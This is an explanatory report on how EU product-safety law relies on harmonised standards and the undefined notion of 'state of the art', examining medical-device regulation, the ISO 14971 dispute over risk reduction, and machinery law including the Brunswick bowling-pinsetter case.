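# State of the art and harmonised standards in EU product-safety law, and what they offer for regulating AI

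## How EU product-safety law uses technical standards

European Union product-safety law consists of regulations and directives that govern which goods firms may sell in the EU's single market, including toys, lifts, machinery, radio equipment and medical devices. Most of these laws set broad, binding safety goals, called "essential requirements", and leave the engineering detail to technical standards written by private standards bodies. Manufacturers do not have to follow the standards, but those who do can gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must start by assuming that the product meets the law. Many of these laws also require manufacturers to take account of "the state of the art", which roughly means the level of technical capability or practice at a given time, but they rarely define the phrase. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the same design to AI systems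 that it classes as high-risk.

### From detailed rules to essential requirements

The design dates from 1985. Until then, European legislators wrote every technical and administrative requirement into the law itself. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, the European Commission's official handbook on this body of law, attributes this mostly to a lack of confidence in manufacturers' rigour on health and safety (European Commission, 2022). The method was unwieldy, not least because member states had to agree to such laws unanimously until 1986.

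In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the Court of Justice considered German rules that kept a French liqueur off the German market. The European Commission read the judgment to mean that a member state could exclude another member state's product only for failing an "essential" requirement. On that reading, legislators had no reason to regulate lesser points, because failing them could not justify a ban. The Council of Ministers drew that conclusion in a resolution of 7 May 1985, known as the New Approach. Legislation would state only essential requirements, standards would supply technical solutions, and products made to those standards would be presumed to meet the requirements. Standards remained voluntary, but a manufacturer who preferred another solution would have to show that it met the requirements.

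Essential requirements define a result to achieve or a hazard to address. For example, a law can require that a product not expose its user to a risk of fire, without naming the plastic for the casing. Legislators try to word the requirements precisely enough for authorities to enforce them even where no standard exists. The law does not need amending each time technology changes, because assessors judge a product by the technical knowledge available when it goes on the market.

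According to the European Commission, the approach works only where legislators can separate essential requirements from technical specifications, the products covered are similar enough to share requirements, and the hazards are suited to standardisation. Legislators adopted about 27 directives under this approach, compared with about 700 traditional ones for industrial products, though each of the 27 tends to cover a whole industrial sector.

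Requirements and standards were not enough, because national authorities had to admit products they had never examined, and the first negotiations showed that they did not yet trust one another's checks. In 1989 and 1990 the Council therefore added common procedures for conformity assessment, the process that shows a product meets the law before sale. The New Legislative Framework, a larger overhaul, followed in July 2008. One of its two main acts, Regulation 765/2008, created a legal basis for market surveillance and for accreditation, the official vetting of bodies that test and certify products. It also settled the meaning of the CE marking. The other, Decision 768/2008, is a template whose definitions, procedures and duties legislators copy into each new product law. The framework also spread responsibility along the supply chain, so that a distributor who sells a product under its own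 name takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

A manufacturer analyses the risks of its product, works out which essential requirements apply, chooses technical solutions and records its reasoning in a technical file. It then completes the conformity assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration, and no public authority awards it.

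### The life of a harmonised standard

Regulation 1025/2012 governs European standards and recognises three bodies that set them: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of these bodies has adopted at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It is then called a cited standard. People often blur the two terms, and the medical-device regulations add to the confusion by using "harmonised standard" to mean only cited standards.

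Medical devices are a well-documented example of the process because of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024). The group consists of member state representatives and is chaired by the Commission. Its guidance is not binding.

The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission asks the standards bodies to write standards for a given law. Before adopting one, the Commission must seek the opinion of a committee of national representatives. The Commission adopted the medical-device request, M/575, on 14 April 2021, and it took effect in May, after CEN and CENELEC had accepted it. Its articles set out the work and the deadlines, and its annexes list existing standards to revise, new standards to write and specific requirements for both. The Commission amended the lists in January 2023 and again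 in May 2024, when it also extended the validity of the request and the deadlines for certain standards.

Those dates show a weakness in the sequence. The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017, but the request took effect only in May 2021, and the Regulation began to apply on 26 May that year. The new law therefore applied to manufacturers before the standards bodies had had time to revise or write standards under it.

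Technical committees at CEN and CENELEC draft the standards with experts from the national standards bodies. They use a controlled vocabulary in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility (Bisconti and Galisai, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026). In the medical field, the committees develop most standards in parallel with ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, and the technical text is substantially the same in the European and international versions. The European edition adds a foreword and an annex that ties the text to EU law.

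While a standard is being drafted, outside experts called Harmonised Standards consultants check the text for the Commission. Up to seven of them cover healthcare engineering. The consultants compare the draft with the legislation and the standardisation request, and report at the first committee draft, the enquiry stage and the formal vote. The Medical Device Coordination Group notes that their reports inform the Commission's decision but do not bind it.

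The consultants also check Annex Z, an added table that matches clauses of the standard to the legal requirements they aim to cover. It also shows which requirements the standard covers only in part or not at all. The Commission cannot cite a standard that lacks an adequate Annex Z. A standard that supports several laws needs one annex for each. EN ISO 15223-1:2021, on the symbols that appear on medical-device labels, needs two because it supports both the regulation on medical devices and the one on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). CEN and CENELEC introduced the annex in 1994 after long discussions with the Commission and the member states about transparency.

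Once the bodies have published a standard, they propose it for citation. The Commission makes a final assessment and may then cite the standard, cite it with restrictions that narrow the presumption, or refuse to cite it. The presumption applies from the date the citation is published. Since December 2018 the Commission has issued citations as implementing decisions in the legislative series of the Official Journal. It previously used simple communications, but changed the practice after a Court of Justice ruling on the legal status of cited standards.

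A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a standard, before or after it is cited, on the ground that it does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults the member states and then decides whether to cite the standard, restrict the citation or withdraw it. The decision changes the standard's legal effect but not the standard itself, which only the standards bodies can revise or abolish.

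Most withdrawals are more routine. The standards bodies' internal rules require them to review each standard at least every five years. When the Commission cites a revised edition, it usually sets a period during which both editions give the presumption of conformity. It can shorten that period, or end the old edition's effect at once, for safety reasons. A manufacturer's certificates under the old edition normally stay valid until they expire.

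### What the presumption does, and for whom

Bisconti and Galisai describe the presumption of conformity as a shift in the evidentiary burden that doesn't change the duty to comply. A manufacturer can point to a method that others have already judged adequate instead of having to defend its own approach in detail.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that a standard's Annex Z lists as covered, and only so far as the manufacturer has applied the matching clauses. Naming a standard in the declaration of conformity without applying it does not give the manufacturer the presumption. The manufacturer need not apply the whole standard, since some clauses may deal with matters that the law does not regulate. A firm that works from the ISO text instead of the European edition gets no presumption, even where the technical content is almost identical.

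A manufacturer that applies a cited standard must still do its own risk assessment. The European Commission states in the Blue Guide that the manufacturer must identify every risk of its product and check whether the standard deals with all of them, because the product may have hazards that the drafters never considered. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, also warns in *Presumption of conformity* that citation does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect.

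An authority can also rebut the presumption by showing that a product fails an essential requirement even though its maker fully followed the cited standard. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the authority, and the product may stay on the market until the authority proves the failure.

A manufacturer that departs from a cited standard may use a national or international standard, a European standard that the Commission has not cited, or its own specifications. It must then show, in more detail than a firm relying on the presumption of conformity, that its solution provides the level of safety the legislation requires. In practice this means a deeper risk assessment, or a gap analysis that compares the solution with the legal requirements point by point. The manufacturer does not have to prove that it has matched the cited standard clause by clause.

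The Medical Device Coordination Group concludes that neither national authorities nor outside assessors may insist on a particular standard, even one they regard as the state of the art. It notes a small exception for symbols and identification colours on medical devices, which must conform to cited standards where such standards exist.

Although standards are voluntary, a small firm with no staff to write its own justification for an alternative may find a standard hard to refuse, and an assessor who knows the standard well will tend to judge the alternative against it.

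### Checks before and after sale

How much outside scrutiny a product gets before sale depends on its risks and complexity. Under the lightest procedure, which the law calls internal control of production, the manufacturer assesses conformity alone and signs the declaration on its own responsibility. Under the strictest procedures, the product must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to do this work. Depending on the procedure, the notified body examines the product's design, the manufacturer's quality system or both. Under some laws, including those on toys, lifts and radio equipment, following cited standards can give the manufacturer a wider choice of procedures or remove the need for a third party. When a notified body assesses a medical device, it must consider cited standards even if the manufacturer claims to follow none of them,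 but it must base its decision on the legal requirements.

National authorities check products already on the market, which is known as market surveillance. Labels give the manufacturer's name and address and a batch or serial number, so inspectors can trace an unsafe item back to the factory and order a withdrawal or recall. When a member state restricts a CE-marked product, the European Commission decides under the safeguard procedure whether the restriction was justified. If it was, and the product complied with a harmonised standard, the Commission accepts a responsibility to open an objection against the standard itself. This process depends on inspectors finding the dangerous product, but one such finding can cause a whole industry to lose its presumption of conformity.

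### Common specifications and the 2026 reform

Where no adequate standard exists, a growing number of laws allow the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements it issues itself by implementing act. The medical-device regulations permit them where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, or where there is a public-health concern to address. The Commission has used them for high-risk in vitro diagnostics, among other things. In this sector, manufacturers have less freedom to depart from common specifications than from standards. An earlier directive on in vitro diagnostics required manufacturers to comply as a general rule and let them depart only for justified reasons and with a solution that was at least equivalent. The current regulations keep that approach. In other laws, common specifications are a fallback, and following them gives a presumption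 of conformity much as following a cited standard would. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, as of July 2024 the Commission had never used this fallback outside the medical field.

The Commission nonetheless wants to use common specifications more widely. A note from the Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records negotiations in March 2026 on a proposal to change how several product laws, including those on machinery and batteries, deal with digitalisation and common specifications. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned that extending the use of such specifications before the planned reform of the standards system risked fragmentation and uncertainty.

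On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. Adach (2026), writing for the open-source policy group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, attributes the proposal to doubts about the legal status of harmonised standards, the arrival of common specifications and the system's limited adaptation to fast-moving technology, especially software. The proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards, define when common specifications may be used instead and allow interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is being developed. It would also guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law. The Commission estimates that the measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*,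 2026). Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the proposal, so the 2012 rules still apply.

### The assumption about the state of the art

EU product-safety law judges products by the know-how of the day they reach the market, but a standard's technical content is fixed when its drafters finish, and manufacturers may rely on it for years afterwards. In the Blue Guide, the European Commission assumes that harmonised standards "reflect generally acknowledgeable state of the art" and that the standards bodies review them regularly. It states this assumption almost in passing, while explaining why it may drop standards that their publishers have stopped maintaining. Elsewhere in the Guide, the Commission says that when a standards body revises a standard, manufacturers with existing certificates and notified bodies must each keep track of changes in the state of the art. These duties would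 be unnecessary if a cited standard could be trusted to stay current. Later sections examine whether the assumption holds, beginning with medical devices, where regulators have tried to describe what "state of the art" means.

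## Medical devices: state of the art as accepted good practice

Regulators and standards bodies in the medical field mostly read "state of the art" as accepted good practice. On this reading, a manufacturer has to match what competent people in the field currently do, but need not adopt the most advanced technique anyone has demonstrated. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, gives encryption as an example. It classes quantum encryption as the state of science, and the methods and key lengths that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency recommends as the state of the art. It considers WEP, an early protocol for securing wireless networks, out of date.

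There are good medical reasons for this reading. A new device may offer larger benefits, but doctors and engineers know less about how its technology fails, so its balance of benefit and risk is not necessarily better than that of an older one. A duty to use the most advanced solution would push manufacturers towards the techniques with the least evidence behind them. It would also raise costs, which could keep devices with an excellent balance of benefit and risk off the market. Accepted practice is also easier to check, because manufacturers and assessors can both look it up in clinical guidelines, standards and the specifications of rival products.

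### The wording of the Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, uses the phrase "state of the art" many times but never defines it. The most important uses are in Annex I, which sets out the law's essential requirements, called "general safety and performance requirements". Under section 1, devices must be safe and effective. Any risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection, "taking into account the generally acknowledged state of the art". Section 4 uses almost the same words for the measures manufacturers take to control risks.

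In both places the state of the art is a reference point for some other judgement, such as whether a risk is acceptable. The words "generally acknowledged" also support the moderate reading, since a technique that only a few laboratories have mastered is not generally acknowledged. For vibration and noise, the legislators instead required manufacturers to reduce risks to "the lowest possible level", taking account of "technical progress" and the means available. This more demanding wording is some evidence that they meant something less strict by "generally acknowledged state of the art".

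The software rule in section 17.2 fits this reading less well. Manufacturers must develop software "in accordance with the state of the art", taking into account the principles of the development life cycle, risk management, information security, verification and validation. The rule omits "generally acknowledged" and makes the state of the art itself the requirement. A strict reader could conclude that software developers face a higher bar than makers of surgical instruments. But the listed principles are ordinary parts of professional software engineering, and none of them requires a developer to use the latest research.

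Article 1(2) extends the Regulation to certain products with no medical purpose, such as those sold for aesthetic use. Those applying the law to these products must consider the state of the art and, "in particular", existing harmonised standards for comparable medical devices. The legislators thus treated standards as leading evidence of the state of the art, though "in particular" implies that there is other evidence too.

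In a master's thesis at the University of Bonn, *“State-of-the-art” in new EU medical device regulations*, Shi (2022) found further variants in the Medical Device Regulation and its sister regulation on in vitro diagnostics, including "state of the art in medicine", "clinical state of the art" and "state of the art of clinical practice". Translations also differ. The Spanish text distinguishes the latest medical knowledge from the current state of technology where the English text uses one phrase. The Johner Institute found that the German text requires the "latest" state of the art in passages on clinical evaluation where the English has no such word. All language versions of EU law have equal authority, so a German manufacturer can reasonably read the law as stricter than an Irish competitor would.

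### Where the definition comes from

The device sector's current definition of the state of the art began outside medicine. The 2004 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 2, a general vocabulary for people who write standards, defined it as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time" in products, processes and services, based on "the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and ...". As Shi explains, the Guide also covers documents that most experts, after consultation and by consensus, acknowledge as reflecting the state of the art. Such a document counts as an "acknowledged rule of technology" when it is approved, but the Guide makes no such presumption about later years.

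In 2018 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group whose members include the EU, the United States, China and Japan, put the definition into its principles for safe devices. It added a note that the state of the art is good practice that is "currently and generally accepted" in technology and medicine, and that the phrase "does not necessarily imply the most technologically advanced solution". ISO/IEC Guide 63, on safety in medical-device standards, included the same text in 2019. The third edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, took it from the Guide. The foreword to the European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2019), lists "state of the art" among three newly defined terms.

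The case for reading "state of the art" as accepted good practice rests largely on the note. Without it, "developed stage of technical capability" could mean something close to the most advanced technology, although "consolidated findings" would exclude untested research. The note also equates "state of the art" with "generally acknowledged state of the art", and on that basis the Johner Institute advises manufacturers to ignore the difference. The institute concedes that the regulations may not draw the line in the same place.

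None of these texts is binding. Shi argues that the IMDRF definition is still a natural guide to the Regulation, because the EU stated in a recital that international guidance, including the forum's, should be taken into account where possible. This gives the definition some weight, but the forum published it a year after the EU adopted the Regulation. Legislators therefore cannot have had that text in mind, though they could have known the 2004 version.

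According to the Johner Institute, the Commission's first standardisation request under the new regulations, in May 2020, barred harmonised standards from defining relevant terms that the regulations left undefined. CEN and CENELEC rejected that request, and the M/575 request replaced it a year later.

### State of the art in clinical evaluation

In a clinical evaluation, the manufacturer gathers and assesses clinical data to show that its device is safe and performs as intended. Here the state of the art includes what else doctors could do for the patient. MEDDEV 2.7/1, a guide that the Commission issued under the older directives, lists the components of the state of the art, including applicable standards and guidance, knowledge of the disease and its natural course, "benchmark devices", and other devices and medical alternatives available to the same patients. The Medical Device Coordination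 Group still quotes this list.

For software that looks for tumours on scans, the alternatives would include rival programs, a radiologist reading the images unaided and a different type of scan. The manufacturer would compare sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected), specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared), time to diagnosis and the frequency of user errors. The Johner Institute recommends looking for this information in clinical literature, patient registers, regulators' databases, professional guidelines, competitors' instructions and bug reports, and the manufacturer's own complaint files. Under MEDDEV 2.7/1, the manufacturer should also record how it searched the literature, including its search terms and selection criteria.

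A rival that does better on one measure does not automatically make a product outdated, because the manufacturer has to judge benefit, performance and safety together. Even so, this use of "state of the art" is more demanding than "accepted good practice" may suggest, because the comparison changes whenever clinical practice improves, even if no standards body has acted. The Johner Institute advises manufacturers to repeat the analysis at least once a year, and notes that a machine learning method can sometimes go from research to obsolete within months. It also criticises MEDDEV 2.7/1 for sometimes equating the state of the art with "current knowledge", which is closer to the state of published science. An assessor who took that wording literally could ask a manufacturer to account for research that few hospitals have yet adopted.

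Reform may extend this duty. In December 2025 the Council of the European Union circulated a Commission proposal that would simplify both device regulations and change how the AI Act lists them. The Commission's evaluation had found that the regulations strengthened safety, but at high and often disproportionate cost. Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity*, a trade-press summary, reports that notified bodies would review certificates periodically throughout their lifetime and consider developments in the state of the art each time.

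### How far manufacturers must reduce risks

Manufacturers can also use accepted practice to judge when they have reduced risk enough. The old device directives required them to reduce risks "as far as possible", and a long dispute over ISO 14971 was about where that duty ended.

The standard describes a process for identifying hazards, estimating and controlling risks, and monitoring the results once the device is in use. In October 2010 a routine review confirmed the 2007 edition by a broad majority. A month later the Commission formally objected to several harmonised standards, including this one, and began examining how far they covered the directives. (*BS EN ISO 14971:2012*, a page by BSI, Britain's national standards body, dates the Commission's concern to 2011.) This led to a new European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), usually called EN ISO 14971:2012. CEN left the international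 text unchanged but added new Annexes Z, the tables that link a standard to the law, with seven "content deviations" between the standard and the law.

| Subject | ISO 14971:2007 | The directive, as the 2012 annex interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may disregard them | The manufacturer must reduce all risks and weigh them against the benefit |
| Threshold of acceptable risk | The manufacturer seems free to set its own | No threshold may apply before the manufacturer has reduced and weighed all risks |
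| Extent of risk reduction | "As low as reasonably practicable", which leaves some room for cost | "As far as possible", with no room for cost |
| Risk-benefit analysis | Unnecessary where risks meet the manufacturer's own criteria | Necessary in every case |
| Types of control measure | The manufacturer may stop once the risk is acceptable | The manufacturer must apply every type that still improves safety |
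| Safe design | "Inherent safety by design", with no explanation | Inherently safe design and construction |
| Information for users | Counts as a way to control risk | Does not reduce the remaining risk any further |

The fifth deviation relied on the directive's requirement that manufacturers choose the most suitable solutions and follow safety principles in the light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". According to the annex, this meant that manufacturers had to apply the types of control measure cumulatively.

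The third deviation caused the most practical difficulty, because almost any product could be made a little safer at some further cost. Notified bodies and industry associations responded in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They argued that a strict reading gave manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk and could keep safe, affordable devices from patients. They also had a legal argument, because the annex's exclusion of cost was hard to reconcile with the directive. One of its recitals had always said that references to reducing risk must take account of existing technology and practice, and of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection.

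They used the state of the art to decide when risk reduction could end. A manufacturer could stop reducing a risk once it had applied the measures in harmonised standards for that type of device. If there were none, it could use other recognised national or international standards, and failing those, its own criteria based on historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art. It could also stop when further measures would not improve safety. The group accepted that manufacturers must not trade safety against business interests. The Commission did not accept the paper, so it remained the working position of manufacturers and the bodies that assessed their devices.

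The 2017 Regulation settled part of the dispute. Section 2 of Annex I defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer can therefore leave out a safeguard if it would make a scanner less accurate and that loss would outweigh the added safety. The definition does not mention cost. On other points the legislators moved towards the standard. Section 4 allows manufacturers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and lists safety information for users as the last of three ways to manage risks. But section 8 requires them to minimise all known and foreseeable risks, including small ones. According to a recital in the diagnostics regulation, manufacturers should take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art in medicine when reducing risks as far as possible. This gives some support to the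 notified bodies' solution, though the recital does not say that following a standard is enough.

Van Vroonhoven, the convener of the ISO 14971 working group, concluded in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that no content deviations remained between the Regulation and the third edition. In this account, the law had changed to align with the risk-management principles the industry already used. The paper also repeats the idea that standards with specific state-of-the-art solutions can supply the end point. Van Vroonhoven was a participant in the dispute, having worked for the manufacturer Philips and belonged to the group that wrote the 2014 consensus paper.

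CEN published the annexes to the third edition in December 2021 as amendment A11. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, they show a closer match with the law than the 2012 annexes did, but require a manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk to comply with the Regulation. A note by the consultancy Critical Catalyst, *Amendment to the European Standard for Risk Management of Medical Devices*, adds that manufacturers must still reduce risks as far as possible and that the regulations override the standard. So the third edition no longer comes with a list of conflicts, but a firm that stops reducing risks at "reasonably practicable" because of cost still cannot rely on the standard to defend that choice.

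### The newest edition and the cited edition

In May 2019 the Commission told national regulators that the most recent editions of standards should count as reflecting the state of the art "regardless of the OJ referencing", meaning whether or not it had cited them in the Official Journal. The Medical Device Coordination Group reports this as the common view. But only a cited edition gives a presumption of conformity, and citation can come years after publication. An older edition may therefore give the presumption when the one that best represents current practice does not.

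ISO 14971 shows how this happens. CEN published the European version of the third edition in December 2019 and told national standards bodies to withdraw conflicting standards by June 2020. The Commission could not cite the new edition because it had no Annex Z, and the annexes of the 2012 edition referred only to the old directives. When the Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, neither edition gave a presumption of conformity with it. The A11 amendment allowed the European Commission (2022) to add the third edition to its list for in vitro diagnostics in May 2022. The Czech database *Information system Product regulation* (nlfnorm.cz) shows it on the corresponding list for other medical devices too.

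The Coordination Group's guidance on what a manufacturer should do in such a gap relies on a distinction between "taking into account" and "compliance". A manufacturer must comply with the legal requirements, whereas it must take the state of the art into account, which means considering it and being able to explain the result. The distinction fits sections 1 and 4 of Annex I, which refer to taking the state of the art into account. It fits the software rule less well, because that rule uses "in accordance with", which implies compliance. Even under that rule, the manufacturer has to comply with the state of the art and not with any particular document that describes it.

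Suppose the maker of the tumour-detection software follows a cited standard, and the standards bodies publish a new edition with an extra clause on corrupted image files. The Commission has not yet cited the new edition. If the firm stays with the old one, it keeps the presumption for the requirements that edition covers. It should still check whether each change in the new edition matters for its product. Corrupted files matter to software that reads scans, so the firm would adopt the new clause, or use another safeguard and record why it is adequate. If a change concerned only implants, the firm could set it aside with a short explanation.

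If the firm moves entirely to the new edition, that edition gives it no presumption of conformity. The Coordination Group warns that following an uncited edition does not in itself show compliance with the law, so the firm must provide further evidence in its technical documentation. Where clauses of the cited edition are unchanged in the new one, the firm can also declare that it meets the cited edition and keep the presumption for those points. For most firms, the safest course is therefore to apply the cited edition and add a documented comparison with the newest. BSI's *Standards and the state of the art* draws much the same lesson from the guidance, that manufacturers should know and consider the latest version even before it is cited.

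A harder problem arises if an assessor thinks the cited edition is out of date. If that edition covers section 4, the presumption seems to extend to the whole section, including the duty to take account of the state of the art. Yet the Commission's 2019 statement implies that a superseded edition no longer reflects the state of the art. For ISO 14971 the conflict is smaller than it looks, because the A11 annexes indicate that for some requirements the standard covers only the risk-management process, not how the manufacturer applies it to a particular device. An assessor can accept that the software firm followed the right process and still ask whether its safeguards against corrupted files are good enough. If a standard specified the safeguards, the assessor would have less room to question them.

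### Voluntary in law, expected in practice

Manufacturers complain that voluntary standards are compulsory in practice. The law requires manufacturers to consider the state of the art, regulators treat the newest standards as the best evidence of it, and notified bodies have to consider cited standards in every assessment. A firm that doesn't follow the standards has to justify its approach to an assessor who can withhold its certificate. The Johner Institute describes regular arguments with auditors over what the state of the art is, and reports delayed approvals, unnecessary redesigns and costly clinical studies. It says that German notified bodies, when asked, would not or could not say whether manufacturers should use the editions cited under the old directives, those intended for citation under the new regulations, or the latest.

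The Coordination Group replies that a standard may not be imposed even in the name of "compliance with the state of the art". This gives a manufacturer a clear answer to an assessor who rejects a device only because it does not follow a certain standard. It helps less when the assessor accepts the alternative in principle but keeps asking for more evidence, because the assessor is entitled to ask whether the device meets the law. The guidance also adds to the pressure on manufacturers by endorsing the view that the newest editions of standards reflect the state of the art. BSI advises manufacturers to discuss with their notified body how it will review their use of standards.

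A standard can also fall below accepted practice. The Johner Institute describes many standards as the minimum on which a committee could agree. It regards IEC 62304, the standard for the life cycle of medical software, as a bare minimum and not a description of how professionals now develop software. If that is right, a developer could follow IEC 62304 in full and still need to do more to meet section 17.2.

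## Machinery: state of the art as a limit on what can be required

In medical-device law, the state of the art is mostly a level that manufacturers must reach. Machinery law also uses the phrase in the manufacturer's favour, as a limit on what the law can demand. A saw cannot cut wood unless part of its blade is exposed, so a rule requiring full protection of operators from moving parts sets a goal that saw makers can only approach.

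Under General Principle 3 of Annex I to the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), usually called the Machinery Directive, the essential requirements are mandatory, but "taking into account the state of the art, it may not be possible" to achieve their objectives. The requirements still bind the manufacturer in that case, who must design and build the machine, "as far as possible", "with the purpose of approaching these objectives".

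Recital 14 is looser than General Principle 3. It calls for the requirements to be applied with discernment, taking account of the state of the art when the machine was built and of "technical and economic requirements". General Principle 3 does not mention cost, and on its own it might excuse only technical impossibility. A manufacturer who argues that an available safeguard costs too much therefore needs the recital. It offers only modest support, because recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights or duties of their own.

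### How the Commission reads the limit

Sections 161 and 162 of the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) explain the phrase "state of the art". The Guide is not binding, but the Commission wrote it for manufacturers, notified bodies and inspectors.

The Commission concludes from recital 14 that the state of the art has a technical and an economic side. Manufacturers must use "the most effective technical means that are available at the time" at a reasonable cost. Whether a cost is reasonable depends on the total cost of that category of machinery and on how serious the harm would be. Cost matters more when the risk is a minor, reversible injury. If the injury could be fatal and an adequate solution already exists, only an extremely high cost could justify leaving it out.

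Suppose a €2,000 sensor can stop a machine when a hand comes near. The maker of a €150,000 metal press that could crush an operator's arm would have to fit it. The maker of a €1,500 packing machine that could at worst bruise a finger could probably use a simpler guard. A €1,500 machine that can kill is the difficult case. The Commission's approach points strongly towards fitting the sensor, even though it would more than double the machine's price. However, the Guide gives no figure at which the cost becomes too high.

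Manufacturers do not have to use solutions that are still at the research stage or not generally available on the market, but they must adopt more effective ones when these become available at a reasonable cost. In this respect the test is stricter than "accepted good practice", the usual reading of "state of the art" for medical devices. For example, if a supplier starts selling a better guard at a reasonable price, machine makers may have to fit it before most of their competitors do.

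The limit moves as better techniques reach the market or existing ones get cheaper, so a design that was once good enough can become inadequate. A manufacturer can only take account of the state of the art at the time it builds a machine, so later advances don't affect machines that have already left the factory. But a firm that keeps producing the same model must upgrade the design, and is allowed time to redesign the machine and change production.

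The European Commission calls harmonised standards "a good indication of the state of the art" when they are adopted, because they rest on consensus between the interested parties. Manufacturers may choose other solutions, but these must be at least as safe as those in the standards. Where no harmonised standard exists, manufacturers can look to international or national standards, draft European standards, recommendations from notified bodies or professional guidelines.

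This can favour firms that follow an old standard, which may be less demanding than the current state of the art. A manufacturer with its own solution must show that it meets the requirements in light of the current state of the art. A competitor that follows a cited standard has the presumption of conformity even if techniques have advanced since the standard was drafted, and keeps it until the Commission withdraws or limits that presumption.

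### The Brunswick case

The EU courts considered the limit in a dispute about pinsetters, the machines that set up the pins at the end of a bowling lane. Brunswick, an American company, sold its GS-X pinsetter in 26 member states. In August 2013 the Swedish Work Environment Authority banned sales of the GS-X and of an add-on set of guards. It also ordered Brunswick to correct the machines already on the market, replace them, or take them back and compensate the owners. By then the authority had been discussing the defects with Brunswick for several years, and the company had fixed only half of them.

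*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1960* (2018) describes the defects. Some were small, such as an emergency-stop sign mounted upside down, but others could cause serious injury. Operators could restart a machine without being able to see whether anyone was in the danger zone. The fences between neighbouring machines were only 500 mm high in some places and missing in others. The walkway between the machines also served as a work platform but was only 190 mm wide. Workers sometimes had to balance on metal edges and could fall into the machine, and at the front the walkway ended in a drop of about a metre.

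Brunswick had cited EN ISO 14122-2:2001, a harmonised standard on platforms and walkways that requires a width of 500 mm, in its declaration of conformity. The company accepted that it had not fully applied the standard. It argued that 190 mm was safe and appropriate given the intended use, how often workers needed access, and the state of the art for the area where the balls return. On the drop, it said workers rarely used the front because existing machines around the world gave access mainly from the back.

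The Commission sent independent experts to inspect a machine in Gustavsberg, and in December 2018 it found the Swedish measures justified. It said that Brunswick could not dismiss the risk of falling by arguing that access was infrequent or by citing "the impossibility to do better". This remark fits the Directive better if it is read narrowly, to mean that a manufacturer that cannot remove a risk must still do what it can to reduce it. Read literally, it would largely negate General Principle 3, which allows manufacturers to argue that they could not do better.

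Brunswick asked the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, to annul the decision, complaining among other things that neither Sweden nor the Commission had analysed the state of the art. The General Court dismissed the action on 8 September 2021 (Case T-152/19). *Brunswick Bowling Products v Commission* (2023), the appeal judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (Case C-694/21 P), summarises the General Court's reasoning. No rule required the authorities to include such an analysis, and its absence did not in itself breach the principle. Harmonised standards take account of the state of the art, and the General Court rejected the argument that a 500 mm walkway went beyond it. Brunswick had been free not to use the standard, but once it relied on it in its declaration, it had to apply it properly.

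The Court of Justice agreed on 27 April 2023, holding that Brunswick had to apply the standard "correctly and in its entirety". Since Brunswick had not, it needed to present another solution with the same level of safety and show that the machines met the essential requirements, which it failed to do. Brunswick also argued that it had developed the machines with the authorities of Denmark, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom, which had found them compliant. The Court replied that a member state does not have to follow the conclusions of other states' authorities.

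The words "in its entirety" seem to conflict with the Commission's usual position that a manufacturer may apply only part of a standard. They are consistent if the Court meant that a firm that cites a standard without qualification cannot ignore any of its clauses. A firm that wants to depart from one clause is safer if it says so and justifies its alternative in the technical file.

EN ISO 14122-2 also doesn't settle the state of the art for every machine, because it covers access to machinery in general. It is good evidence that 500 mm walkways are feasible on most machines, but not that one fits between two bowling lanes. A manufacturer could in principle prove that its product leaves no room for one. Brunswick lost because it had the burden of proof and didn't meet it.

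### Who has to prove what

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that manufacturers may choose how to assess their machines, but must ensure conformity and demonstrate it in the technical file. Brunswick complained that the Commission had never asked for its file, but the Court held that this did not shift the burden of proof to the Commission.

A manufacturer that departs from a cited standard has to justify its own solution, so a manufacturer that claims it cannot meet an objective has to prove that too. A convincing file would describe the solutions the firm considered, explain why each was unavailable or too expensive, and show why the chosen design comes closest to the objective. Brunswick's appeal to the design of existing machines did not persuade the Commission, which suggests that common practice in an industry is not enough.

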